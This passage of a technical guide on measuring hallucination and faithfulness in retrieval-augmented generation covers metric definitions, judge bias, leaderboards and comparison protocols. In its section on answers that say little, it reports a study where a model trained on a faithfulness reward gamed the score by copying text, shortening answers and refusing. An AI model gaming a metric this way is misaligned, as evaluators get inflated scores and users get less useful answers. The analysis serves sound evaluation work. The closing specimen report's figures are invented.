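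Trained detectors can vary even more. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama-2 five times each, changing only the random seed. One run of each size failed completely. Over the other four runs, the larger model had an average F1 of 78.8 and the smaller one 74.8, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from -5.5 to 13.4. Comparing a single run of each could easily have been misleading.

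The system being tested may change its answers too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found mostly reliable answers but a handful of clear inconsistencies.

Repeated runs reduce the noise from differences between runs, but not the noise from differences between questions. Suppose each accounts for half the variance in the hallucination rate between answers. Asking each question three times would shorten the confidence interval by 18%, while asking three times as many questions once each would shorten it by 42% for the same number of answers. If each question is asked three times, the bootstrap should resample its three answers together. Repeating the judge's verdicts doesn't remove its bias, because a judge that misreads a certain kind of claim will probably do so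 every time.

### When the judge finds no hallucinations

If none of 150 answers contains a hallucination, every bootstrap sample also has none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The true rate may well be higher. If a share $\pi$ of all answers contained a hallucination, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers would be $(1-\pi)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $\pi$ for which this chance is 5%:

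$$\pi = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 150 answers the limit is 2.0%. To claim a rate below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 answers without a hallucination.

The same formula works for claims if $n$ is the equivalent number of independent claims. The limit is about 0.6% for $n = 536$, compared with 0.2% for all 1,500 claims. But $r$ can't be estimated from a test without hallucinations, so the evaluator has to take it from earlier results or assume a cautious value.

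These limits also assume that the judge catches every hallucinated answer. If it doesn't, the evaluator should divide the limit by the judge's sensitivity, which is the fraction it does catch. For 150 answers, the limit rises from 2.0% to 2.5% if the judge catches 80% of hallucinated answers, and to 10% if it catches 20%.

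## What a high faithfulness rate can hide

A system with a faithfulness rate close to 100% can give bad answers, even if every label is right. The rate doesn't show whether the evidence is correct, what the answers leave out, or whether they address the question. The table lists ways an assistant could score well and still fail an employee who asks about parental leave, along with a measure that would expose each failure.

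| Failure | Example | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong or outdated. | The assistant correctly reports last year's policy. | Source validity |
| The answer omits something essential. | It says that staff can take 16 weeks, but not that they must apply in writing. | Completeness |
| It gives one side of a conflict. | It quotes one of two policies that disagree. | Share of known conflicts that the answers mention |
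| It answers a different question. | Asked about pay, it explains how to apply. | Relevance |
| It says very little. | "The company has a leave policy." | Refusal rate and answer length |
| Its one error is serious. | It gets nine details right and the deadline wrong. | Error rate on critical claims |

### Faithful to a wrong source

Measuring how often faithful claims are false requires labeling the same claims for both faithfulness and truth. Fadeeva and colleagues did this for answers to 76 questions. They took the 44 RAGTruth questions with the most hallucinated claims and had GPT-4 write 32 technical how-to questions. Four small models answered with three retrieved passages per question. GPT-4o with web search labeled the claims, and people rechecked every claim it labeled false or unverifiable.

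| Model | Claims | True | False | Truth unclear | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1,782 | 91.0% | 5.8% | 3.1% | 37.3% | 62.6% |
| Falcon 3B | 1,548 | 91.4% | 6.0% | 2.6% | 38.2% | 61.5% |
| Llama 8B | 800 | 89.4% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 34.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4B | 800 | 88.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 44.7% | 54.5% |

These separate totals for truth and faithfulness don't show how many claims were both faithful and false, but they do limit the possible number. For Llama 3B, about 103 claims were false and 665 were faithful, so even if all the false claims were faithful, fewer than one in six faithful claims would be false. The true and unfaithful shares add up to 153.6%, so at least 53.6% of all the claims must have been both true and unfaithful. The study's unusual prompt, mentioned earlier, inflates that figure.

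Faithfulness was also a poor guide to which claims were false. AlignScore, a small model that estimates how well a text supports a claim, scored 0.075 at detecting Llama 3B's false claims, where guessing scores about 0.06 and a perfect detector scores 1. In another test, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a changed date or place. AlignScore was then slightly worse than chance at picking out wrong answers (-0.028, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probability the model assigned to the same answer without the passages worked much better (0.412). An evaluator who suspects bad sources can therefore get some warning by checking how likely the model is to give the same answer without them.

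Documents can also become wrong with age. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies. As an example of legal change, they cite the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. An answer based on a 2020 guide to *Chevron* could be faithful to the guide but wrong about current law, and someone who relied on it could lose a case.

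Ahmed and colleagues first asked models questions without documents, then added one outdated document. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones. In a test with two weaker models and a neutrally labeled document, Llama changed 30% of its correct answers and Qwen changed 37%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with information from their training, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Developers often use instructions like this to prevent hallucinations, so such an instruction can raise the faithfulness rate and also produce more wrong answers.

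The companion measure is source validity, the share of claims whose source still applied when the user asked the question. A publication date isn't enough to calculate it, since a ten-year-old rule may still be in force. Ahmed and colleagues also found that dates gave models little help. For each of 50 reversals in guidance, they gave models the same old document with a current date set either before or after the change, and the answers differed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. It therefore makes sense to store each document's expiry date, where one exists, for both the system and the evaluator to use.

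### Omissions and one-sided answers

*MedRAGChecker* discusses a retrieved passage that describes aspirin as effective against fever but warns of Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children with viral infections. Suppose a parent asks what to give a child with the flu, and the assistant replies only that aspirin reduces fever. The reply is 100% faithful to the passage, but following it could seriously harm the child.

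A faithfulness check can't catch this because it only checks claims the answer makes, and the missing warning isn't one of them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how badly judges detect omissions in a related task, checking clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it added or altered something.

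A judge that checked only faithfulness and answered yes or no ranked a note with added or altered content below the correct note 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with omissions, the figure was 50.0%, no better than chance. Fox and colleagues then had the judge also check completeness and give scores from 0 to 10, and they combined eight attempts, but the figure for omissions rose only to 63.4%.

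Listing the facts in the consultation and checking whether the note contained each one worked better. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most of the omissions, so completeness is hard to measure automatically even with a sensible method.

To use this method on retrieval-augmented answers, an evaluator has to limit the list to what the question requires. A clinical note should record most of what matters in a consultation, but a good answer leaves out most of what is in the retrieved passages. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) takes "must-have" statements from a reference answer and measures completeness as the share that the response covers. Adding retrieval reduced the share of responses that covered every must-have statement by 2.5% for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1.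 Poor retrieval was only part of the reason, because GPT-4o's score also fell, from 65.3% to 60.6%, on statements that a retrieved passage supported but the model didn't cite.

Writing such lists takes expert time, but experts seem to care whether an answer is complete. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), all ten experts mentioned some kind of incompleteness before anyone prompted them to look for it. One answer about a method's limitations left out its exponential scaling, which caused all the other computational problems.

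An answer can also omit evidence by reporting only one side of a conflict. Suppose a 2015 trial found that a drug reduced deaths and a larger trial in 2022 found no effect. Under the rules given earlier, "the drug reduces deaths" would be ambiguous if the evidence included both trials, but "a 2015 trial found that the drug reduced deaths" would be faithful. An answer containing only claims like the second could get a perfect score and still badly mislead a doctor. To detect this, the evaluator can identify in advance the questions whose sources conflict, then count how many answers mention the conflict.

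### Answers to a different question

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a type of answer that is factual and draws on related information in the documents but doesn't address the query. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* calls this "question redirection". This failure is natural for a system that searches by similarity, because the search may return a passage on a neighboring topic, which the model may then summarize faithfully.

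Relevance measures are meant to catch faithful answers that don't address the user's question. The one in Ragas has a language model write questions that the answer would fit, then measures how similar they are to the user's question. This should catch an answer on the wrong subject, but it may miss one that explains leave for employees when the user asked about contractors, since the two questions differ by a word. For close cases, it is probably safer to ask a judge whether the answer resolves the user's question.

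### Scoring well by saying little

*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question can score 100% for faithfulness. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system given no documents scored 0.978 for faithfulness. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), three systems were right 97.0% to 98.0% of the time when they answered, but the lowest refusal rate was 0.2% and the highest was more than fifty times that.

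A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the documents contained the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* therefore includes questions whose answers are definitely missing from the documents. If a system answers one of these, even correctly, it must have used something other than the documents. An evaluator can report the refusal rate separately for the two kinds of question. The rate should be low when the documents contain the answer and high when they don't.

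A system can also avoid risk without refusing. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B by rewarding it for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. They also tried adding a penalty for drifting from the original model or for copying. The last column of the table shows how often the answers contained the expected short answers.

| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Copied text | Refusals | Expected answers found |
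|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 14 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3% | 60 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 37 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three kinds of training raised the faithfulness rate and made the answers less informative. With the reward alone, the model produced a fifth as much text and copied most of what it wrote. Penalizing copying made it refuse nearly two thirds of the questions.

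The reason copying pays is simple. Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that the passages support, and $s_a$ the same share for sentences the model wrote itself. The faithfulness rate is

$$F = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$ and the faithfulness rate rises with $\rho$. In the human labels from RAGTruth, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others were unsupported. At these rates, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% would lift the faithfulness rate from 91.9% to 95.0% without making the model's own sentences any more reliable.

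Copying is sometimes useful, as when a lawyer prefers the exact words of a contract, and a short answer is often the best one. But a reader who wants several documents combined and explained needs the model to write its own sentences. Pham and colleagues therefore report the error rate for those sentences separately, along with answer length, the copied share, the refusal rate and the share of sentences too empty to need evidence. When they changed the reward to credit only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that added something new, the error rate on its own sentences fell by 38% in the median test, and the model wrote 46% more supported ones.

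### Questions that the documents only partly answer

Sometimes the right response is to answer part of a question and say that the documents don't cover the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a pilot study of this situation. It uses five three-part questions. One asks whether a visa applicant must pay the British health surcharge, whether health care is then free, and whether this covers the family. Each question comes with six versions of the reference material, which leave out different parts. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each of the 30 cases five times.

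Without an instruction to keep to the material, Claude made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so for 90%. A one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material, and to say when it didn't cover something, reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With that instruction, Llama also failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Mohammadi scores each part separately, so the results show both unsupported claims and failures to answer.

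Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but the model answered a question about using one with an unqualified "No".

Mohammadi also ran Ragas on 20 answers he had labeled by hand. All 20 scored below 1, including five he judged clean, and no cutoff separated the clean answers from the rest. Ragas had counted advice, arithmetic and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Ragas measures whether an answer stays within its context, so Mohammadi doesn't consider this a flaw. He concludes that such a measure is unsuitable when the material is deliberately incomplete and the model should say so. An evaluator could probably avoid much of the problem with the rules described earlier, under which refusals yield no claims and judges may use arithmetic.

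The comparison between the two models depended on the judge. The table shows the share of parts each model handled correctly without the extra instruction, either by answering from the material alone or by making no claim about a missing part.

| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 44% | 10 points (1 to 19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 32% | -2 points (-11 to 8) |

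Sonnet found many more unsupported additions in otherwise correct answers than Haiku did. Haiku may have been lenient in general or may have favored its own answers, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

This is a very small study. One person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels, and both judges come from the same company. Mohammadi's own labels for 30 parts matched Haiku's on 20 and Sonnet's on 22. The exact rates therefore don't mean much for other systems, but the study shows that a clear lead can disappear when the judge changes.

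### Errors that matter more than others

Suppose two assistants each write ten claims about a medicine. One gets the color of the tablet wrong and the other gets the dose wrong. Both have a hallucination rate of 10%. To separate them, the evaluator can give claim $i$ a weight $w_i$ for its importance and calculate

$$H_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the claim is hallucinated and 0 if it isn't. If the dose has a weight of 10 and the other nine claims have a weight of 1, the total weight is 19. The assistant that got the color wrong scores 1/19, or 5%, and the one that got the dose wrong scores 10/19, or 53%.

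*MedRAGChecker* uses a simple version of this idea. Its safety-error rate is the share of claims about a drug and a disease, or a drug and a side effect, that the checker labels contradicted. In effect, these claims have a weight of 1 and all others 0. The table shows two models' results on LiveQA, a set of consumer health questions.

| Model | Faithful | Contradicted | Safety errors |
|---|---|---|---|
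| Med-Qwen2-7B | 72.4% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| Meditron3-8B | 72.3% | 11.3% | 9.5% |

The first two columns are almost identical, so only the safety-error rate gives any reason to prefer Med-Qwen2, and that reason is weak. The set has 104 questions and the models averaged between five and six claims per answer, so the difference amounts to about ten claims at most and could easily be chance. The measure also ignores drug claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, which might include an invented side effect, and it can't detect a missing warning.

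The main objection to weights is that they add another judgment to a measure that already depends on several. In the medicine example, changing the dose's weight from 10 to 3 would reduce the second assistant's rate from 53% to 25%, and nothing in the answers determines which weight is right. People could choose weights to get the result they want.

Judges may not agree on what is important. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of the same clinical details without written rules, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.177). With written rules, two other models reached 0.662, though on a different set of details. A clinician who wasn't involved in the study later applied the rules to 12 findings, matching the original grade on nine and differing by one step on three. Written rules can evidently make grades fairly consistent, but consistent grades may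 still be wrong.

Leaving out weights is also a judgment about importance, since it treats a tablet's color as equal to its dose. A reasonable compromise is to list a few kinds of critical claims, such as doses, deadlines and amounts of money, before the evaluation and report their error rate next to the unweighted rate. Readers can then see how many errors were critical without accepting a weighting formula.

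### When a single number is enough

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed automatic measures of generated text and found none that worked well for every purpose. It recommends choosing several that complement each other. But someone who has to rank 50 systems needs a single order, and an automated decision on whether to release a software update requires a pass mark.

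For ranking, it is possible to build refusals into the score. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, so a system that refuses everything scores zero. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* makes errors cost more than correct answers earn. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the system has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$. This is better than refusing only if

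$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With $k = 1$, a system should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $k = 3$, when it is more than 75% sure.

The ranking can depend on $k$, the penalty for each wrong answer. Suppose one system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 60 correctly and refuses 40. Both score 60 with $k = 1$. With $k = 3$, the first scores 20 and the second still scores 60. A hospital might want a higher penalty than a search engine would, so a ranking is useful only to people who accept its penalty. *Trust or Abstain?* also reports how many questions each method answered and how well it chose which questions to refuse.

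A plain faithfulness rate works well as a regression test, which checks whether a change has made a system worse. If the questions, documents, extractor and judge stay the same, many of the judge's errors will affect both versions equally. A fall from 95% to 88% after an update is a good reason to read some answers, even if neither figure is accurate. The rate can also serve as an alarm in continuous monitoring. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that older metrics, which counted matching words, were better at identifying poor systems than at separating average ones from good ones. If the same is true of faithfulness rates, they are better suited to flagging problems than to choosing between two strong systems.

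A rise in the faithfulness rate needs more checking than a fall. The model that Pham and colleagues trained went from 87.1% to 98.9% while its answers became much less useful, and a test that flagged only falls would have passed it. Adding limits on answer length and refusals to the test would have caught this with almost no extra work. With those limits in place, a single rate is enough if the only question is whether a system departs from its documents more often than before.

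## Comparing systems and reporting the results

Two systems may have different published faithfulness rates because one gives more faithful answers. The rates may also differ because evaluation tools use the same names for different calculations.

### Same names, different formulas

Let $n_E$, $n_C$ and $n_N$ be the numbers of entailed, contradicted and neutral (unsupported) claims, and $n$ their total.

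Ragas defines faithfulness as $n_E/n$. According to its documentation, DeepEval, another open-source toolkit, counts a claim as truthful unless the evidence contradicts it, so its default score is $(n_E+n_N)/n$.

Three other tools define faithfulness as Ragas does but define hallucination differently from one another. *MedRAGChecker* counts only contradicted claims as hallucinations. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025), which tests systems that answer from images as well as text, counts only neutral claims. No claim counts as a hallucination under both definitions, although Ji is the first author of both papers. In *RAGChecker*, Ru and colleagues count claims that neither the passages nor a reference answer supports.

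The ten-claim parental leave answer shows how much this matters. These tools have no labels for ambiguous or unverified claims, so suppose the judge labels both as neutral. The answer then has six entailed claims, one contradicted claim (the deadline) and three neutral ones (health insurance, interns and full pay).

| Tool | Faithfulness | Score | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
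| Ragas | $n_E/n$ | 60% | None | |
| DeepEval, default | $(n_E+n_N)/n$ | 90% | Separate metric | |
| RAGChecker | $n_E/n$ | 60% | Claims in neither the passages nor the reference answer, divided by $n$ | Needs a reference answer |
| MedRAGChecker | $n_E/n$ | 60% | $n_C/n$ | 10% |
| MRAG-Suite | $n_E/n$ | 60% | $n_N/n$ | 30% |
| Contradicted and neutral claims both count | $n_E/n$ | 60% | $(n_C+n_N)/n$ | 40% |

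The same answer can be scored as 60% or 90% faithful, with a hallucination rate from 10% to 40%. RAGChecker's hallucination rate could be from 0% to 40%, depending on the reference answer. If the reference answer supported the health insurance claim but none of the other three, the rate would be 30%, and the insurance claim would count as self-knowledge.

The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. The table below gives rates for two medical models from *MedRAGChecker*, averaged over four sets of questions. A group of small models checked the claims against the retrieved text. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

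| Model | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral | Contradicted or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 67.3% | 24.3% | 8.4% | 32.7% |
| Meditron3-8B | 52.7% | 14.6% | 32.7% | 47.3% |

The ranking of Meditron3 and Med42 by hallucination rate depends on both the definition of the rate and the judge. Meditron3 has the lower rate if only contradicted claims count, and Med42 has the lower rate under the other two definitions. When GPT-4.1 checked the claims instead, Med42 had the lower rate under all three.

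A quick way to check whether published rates match their definitions is to add them up. Under the MRAG-Suite formulas, the faithfulness and hallucination rates can't total more than 100%, because no claim is both entailed and neutral. But Ji reports a faithfulness rate of 39.5% and a hallucination rate of 85.1% for Claude 3.5 on one set of image questions. These add up to 124.6%, so at least one of them must have been calculated differently.

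Rules for combining evidence differ too. MRAG-Suite counts a claim as entailed if any retrieved item supports it, even if another item contradicts it. Such a claim would normally be ambiguous under the four labels.

Sometimes a tool's documentation doesn't match the formula it refers to. The monitoring software company Datadog offers a faithfulness score based on the one in Ragas. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes it as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total number of statements. By that formula, the parental leave answer would score 10%, and a lower score would be better. But the page links to the Ragas documentation, which defines the score as the share of supported claims. An evaluator can find out which formula a program uses by running it on a short answer whose labels are known.

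### DeepEval's default

DeepEval's default counts a claim as faithful unless the evidence contradicts it, so it gives full credit for invented details on subjects the evidence doesn't cover. If the assistant added that parents on leave receive a free stroller, and the policy had nothing about strollers, the score would rise from 9/10 (90%) to 10/11 (91%).

DeepEval's `penalize_ambiguous_claims` setting stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful, but it is off by default. "Ambiguous" here probably means that the evidence doesn't settle the claim, not that two labels are defensible. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a similar metric for the programming language Elixir, lists the verdicts "yes", "no" and "idk", where "idk" is for claims the judge can't verify. If DeepEval's setting works the same way, turning it on would lower the parental leave answer's score from 90% to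 60%.

DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent on this point. Its FAQ says that even a true claim is unfaithful if the retrieved text doesn't contain it. This is the Ragas rule, but the default described earlier on the same page counts only contradicted claims as unfaithful. Under that default, a score of 90% means only that the judge found contradictions in 10% of the claims. A developer who read only the FAQ would think the evidence supported 90% of them.

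Under other settings, the software calculates the score differently but still labels it "faithfulness". In one mode, a model called Jev estimates the probability that each claim is truthful. The software accepts claims above 0.65, treats those below 0.35 as contradictory and calls the rest borderline. In another mode, Jev answers three questions about the whole answer, and the score is a weighted average of the results, not a share of claims.

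Developers can also limit how many facts the judge extracts from the evidence. With fewer facts to contradict, an answer may score higher under the default rule. Evaluators who publish a DeepEval score should therefore report the mode and all the settings.

### A system with no documents

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in May 2026, shows that the default can be misleading. The study tested five ways of searching about 40,000 biomedical passages, plus a system that received no documents, on the same 250 questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and judged them through DeepEval.

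| System | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Five systems with documents | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No documents | 0.978 (95% interval 0.965 to 0.990) | 0.287 |

The system without documents scored highest because its claims had no evidence to contradict. The researchers call this result an artifact of the measurement. Their paper also defines faithfulness as whether the context supports every claim, and by that definition none of this system's claims would have been faithful.

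Without evidence, the judge had no grounds for finding a contradiction, so a consistent judge would have given every answer a perfect score. The overall score fell 0.022 short, presumably because GPT-4o-mini found a few contradictions anyway.

The low relevancy score revealed the problem here, but it could be harder to notice in an ordinary comparison. A system that retrieves passages about the wrong subject has less relevant evidence for its answers to contradict, so it may score better than a system that retrieves good passages.

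The other five systems scored similarly, and the researchers conclude from this that their prompt suppresses hallucinations whichever search method supplies the passages. That may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it because the metric accepts unsupported claims.

### What three leaderboards count

A leaderboard gives every model the same test, which removes many of these differences. But rates from two leaderboards are comparable only if they count the same thing.

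Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles. Its detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count toward this rate, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized. When the current version launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%.

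FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind test, also scores whole responses, but a higher score is better. A response passes only if it addresses the user's request and the supplied document supports every claim that needs support. An evasive response therefore counts as a failure, whereas Vectara excludes refusals from its rate.

This choice can matter a good deal. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* covers the wider FACTS suite, which also tests factual accuracy. In one measure, GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of all questions but 64.3% of those it attempted, because it declined about 13%. These are accuracy figures, not Grounding scores.

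*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of claims whose cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support them. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, import or function call.

| Leaderboard | The rate is a share of | Evidence | What fails |
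|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summaries | The article | A summary with an HHEM score below 0.5 |
| FACTS Grounding | Responses | The supplied document | A response with unsupported content, or one that doesn't address the request |
| HalluHard | Claims, or responses for programming | The cited source, or web search for programming | A claim with a missing or unsupportive source, or a response with invented code elements |

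The overall HalluHard rate is the average of the four subjects, so it mixes two kinds of rate. These were the February 2026 results for two models with web search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Overall | Average without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% | 45.7% |

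Opus leads by 8 points overall, but by 15 points on the three subjects with claim-level rates. GPT-5.2 does much better on programming.

To save money, Fan and colleagues check only five random claims from each response. They argue that this keeps models comparable when some write fewer or less informative claims. Sampling stops long responses from dominating the average, so the result is similar to a per-answer mean. But it doesn't correct for padding, because adding obvious true claims lowers the hallucinated share of a random sample just as it lowers the hallucinated share of all claims.

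The extractor also keeps only claims with a reference, so uncited claims don't affect the rate. Fan and colleagues tested their judge on about 120 claims from ten responses. It agreed with people 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

A model's hallucination rate can differ greatly between leaderboards. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard and 61.9% on HalluHard without web search. Vectara's task is to summarize an article that the model can see, while HalluHard requires it to cite sources from memory. Vectara's rate is a percentage of summaries, and comparing claim-level rates would probably widen the gap. If each summary contained ten claims and errors were independent, a rate of 13.6% would mean that about 1.5% of claims were hallucinated.

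The same model can have very different rates on two leaderboards from one company. In August 2025, o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8% on an earlier version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, discussed above. On Vectara's second leaderboard, its rate was 12.52%, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The second leaderboard uses a different judge and gives it human-labeled examples, following Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge method. It also includes question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

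### A protocol for comparing two systems

The safest approach is to run both systems through the same evaluation:

1. **Questions.** Ask both systems the same questions in the same period, and save every answer, including refusals.
2. **Evidence.** Apply one evidence rule to both, and save the text that each system received.
3. **Claims.** Use the same extractor, prompt and settings. If one system has far more claims per answer, read some of its claims to see whether the answers are longer or the extractor is splitting them more finely.
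4. **Judge.** Use the same judge and settings, and hide which system wrote each claim. Have people label a random sample from each system, so that a difference in the judge's accuracy can show up.
5. **Undecided claims.** Make the same effort to settle them for both systems, then calculate bounds for each.
6. **Comparison.** Choose the main rate in advance and compare the systems question by question.

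The last step makes the comparison more precise because some questions are hard for every system. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the hallucinated shares of the two answers to question $i$. If the shares have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across questions and correlation $\rho$, the average difference over $n$ questions has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

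Without pairing, the last term disappears. If the standard deviations are equal and $\rho = 0.5$, pairing halves the variance, just as doubling the number of questions would.

For pooled rates, the evaluator can use the bootstrap described earlier, keeping both systems' answers to each question together and calculating the difference between the two rates in each round.

The biomedical study used the same questions for every system but published a separate interval for each. Of the five systems with documents, reranking had the highest faithfulness score, at 0.902 (0.879 to 0.922), and hybrid search tied for the lowest, at 0.893 (0.870 to 0.914). Their intervals overlap, but that doesn't prove the two systems are equal. By the formula above, a paired analysis would have separated them only if the correlation between their scores exceeded about 0.91, which seems unlikely.

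For response-level rates, only the questions on which the systems differ affect the estimated gap. Let $b$ be the number of questions on which only system A's answer contains a hallucination, and $c$ the number on which only system B's does. The difference and its standard error are

$$D = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If either system refuses a question, the evaluator should leave that question out of the paired comparison, report it separately, and look at how the other system did on it.

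Even a careful comparison of faithfulness doesn't show which answers people would prefer. Ru and colleagues had annotators compare 280 pairs of answers. Differences in Ragas faithfulness scores correlated at only 0.08 with the annotators' overall preferences, while two annotators' preferences correlated at 0.70 with each other.

### When the systems retrieve different documents

Two products will usually retrieve different passages for the same question, so even under the same evidence rule, the judge checks their claims against different texts. Retrieving more text also increases the chance that some passage will support a given claim. When Ru and colleagues increased the number of passages from 5 to 20, the average faithfulness of the systems they tested rose from 88.1% to 92.2%. Some of that gain may be real, since the models had more text to draw on.

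The right evidence depends on the purpose of the comparison:

- **To choose a product,** check each system against its own passages. The rate then reflects the search and the model together, as it would in use.
- **To choose a model,** give every model the same passages. Any difference in faithfulness then comes from the models.
- **To see whether claims are traceable to the collection,** check both systems against all the passages that either one retrieved. This removes the advantage of retrieving more text, but it may give a system credit for a claim that it couldn't have taken from its own passages. It works best as a second figure next to the main rate.

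An evaluator who can swap components can separate the effect of the search system from the effect of the model by testing every combination. Ru and colleagues did this with 4,162 questions. The table shows the faithfulness of four of their eight systems.

| Retriever | GPT-4 | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 87.9% | 93.2% |
| E5-Mistral (vector search) | 92.9% | 95.9% |

In the full table, Llama was more faithful than GPT-4 with either retriever, and vector search led to more faithful answers than keyword search with either model. These advantages almost cancel out between keyword search with Llama (93.2%) and vector search with GPT-4 (92.9%), so a comparison of only those two systems would miss both.

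Measuring how much of the necessary information each search finds also helps. Ru and colleagues measure this as the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, which was 74.0% for keyword search and 83.5% for vector search. If a product scores low on both this measure and faithfulness, improving the search may help more than replacing the model.

Some sources are also harder to use or check than others. On HalluHard's research questions, the cited source didn't support the claim in 29.5% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open directly. They think this probably explains the difference. If so, the difference is partly due to the sources each model cited.

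They left out Gemini with web search altogether because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned. If only some of the links had failed, the affected claims would have counted as unverified.

### A specimen report

The following report compares two assistants that answer employees' questions about company policy. All the figures are invented.

> **Setup.** Both assistants answered the same 200 questions in the same week. The evidence was everything each assistant retrieved. The same extractor and judge model processed all the answers, and the judge didn't know which assistant had written a claim. People also labeled 200 claims from each assistant, chosen at random from those the judge had given a definite label.

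| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | | |
| Refusals when the documents contained the answer (190 questions) | 3 | 11 |
| Refusals when they didn't (10 questions) | 7 | 9 |
| Questions answered | 190 | 180 |
| Claims per answer | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| **Claims** | | |
| Faithful | 1,307 | 983 |
| Hallucinated | 152 | 65 |
| Ambiguous | 23 | 14 |
| Unverified | 38 | 18 |
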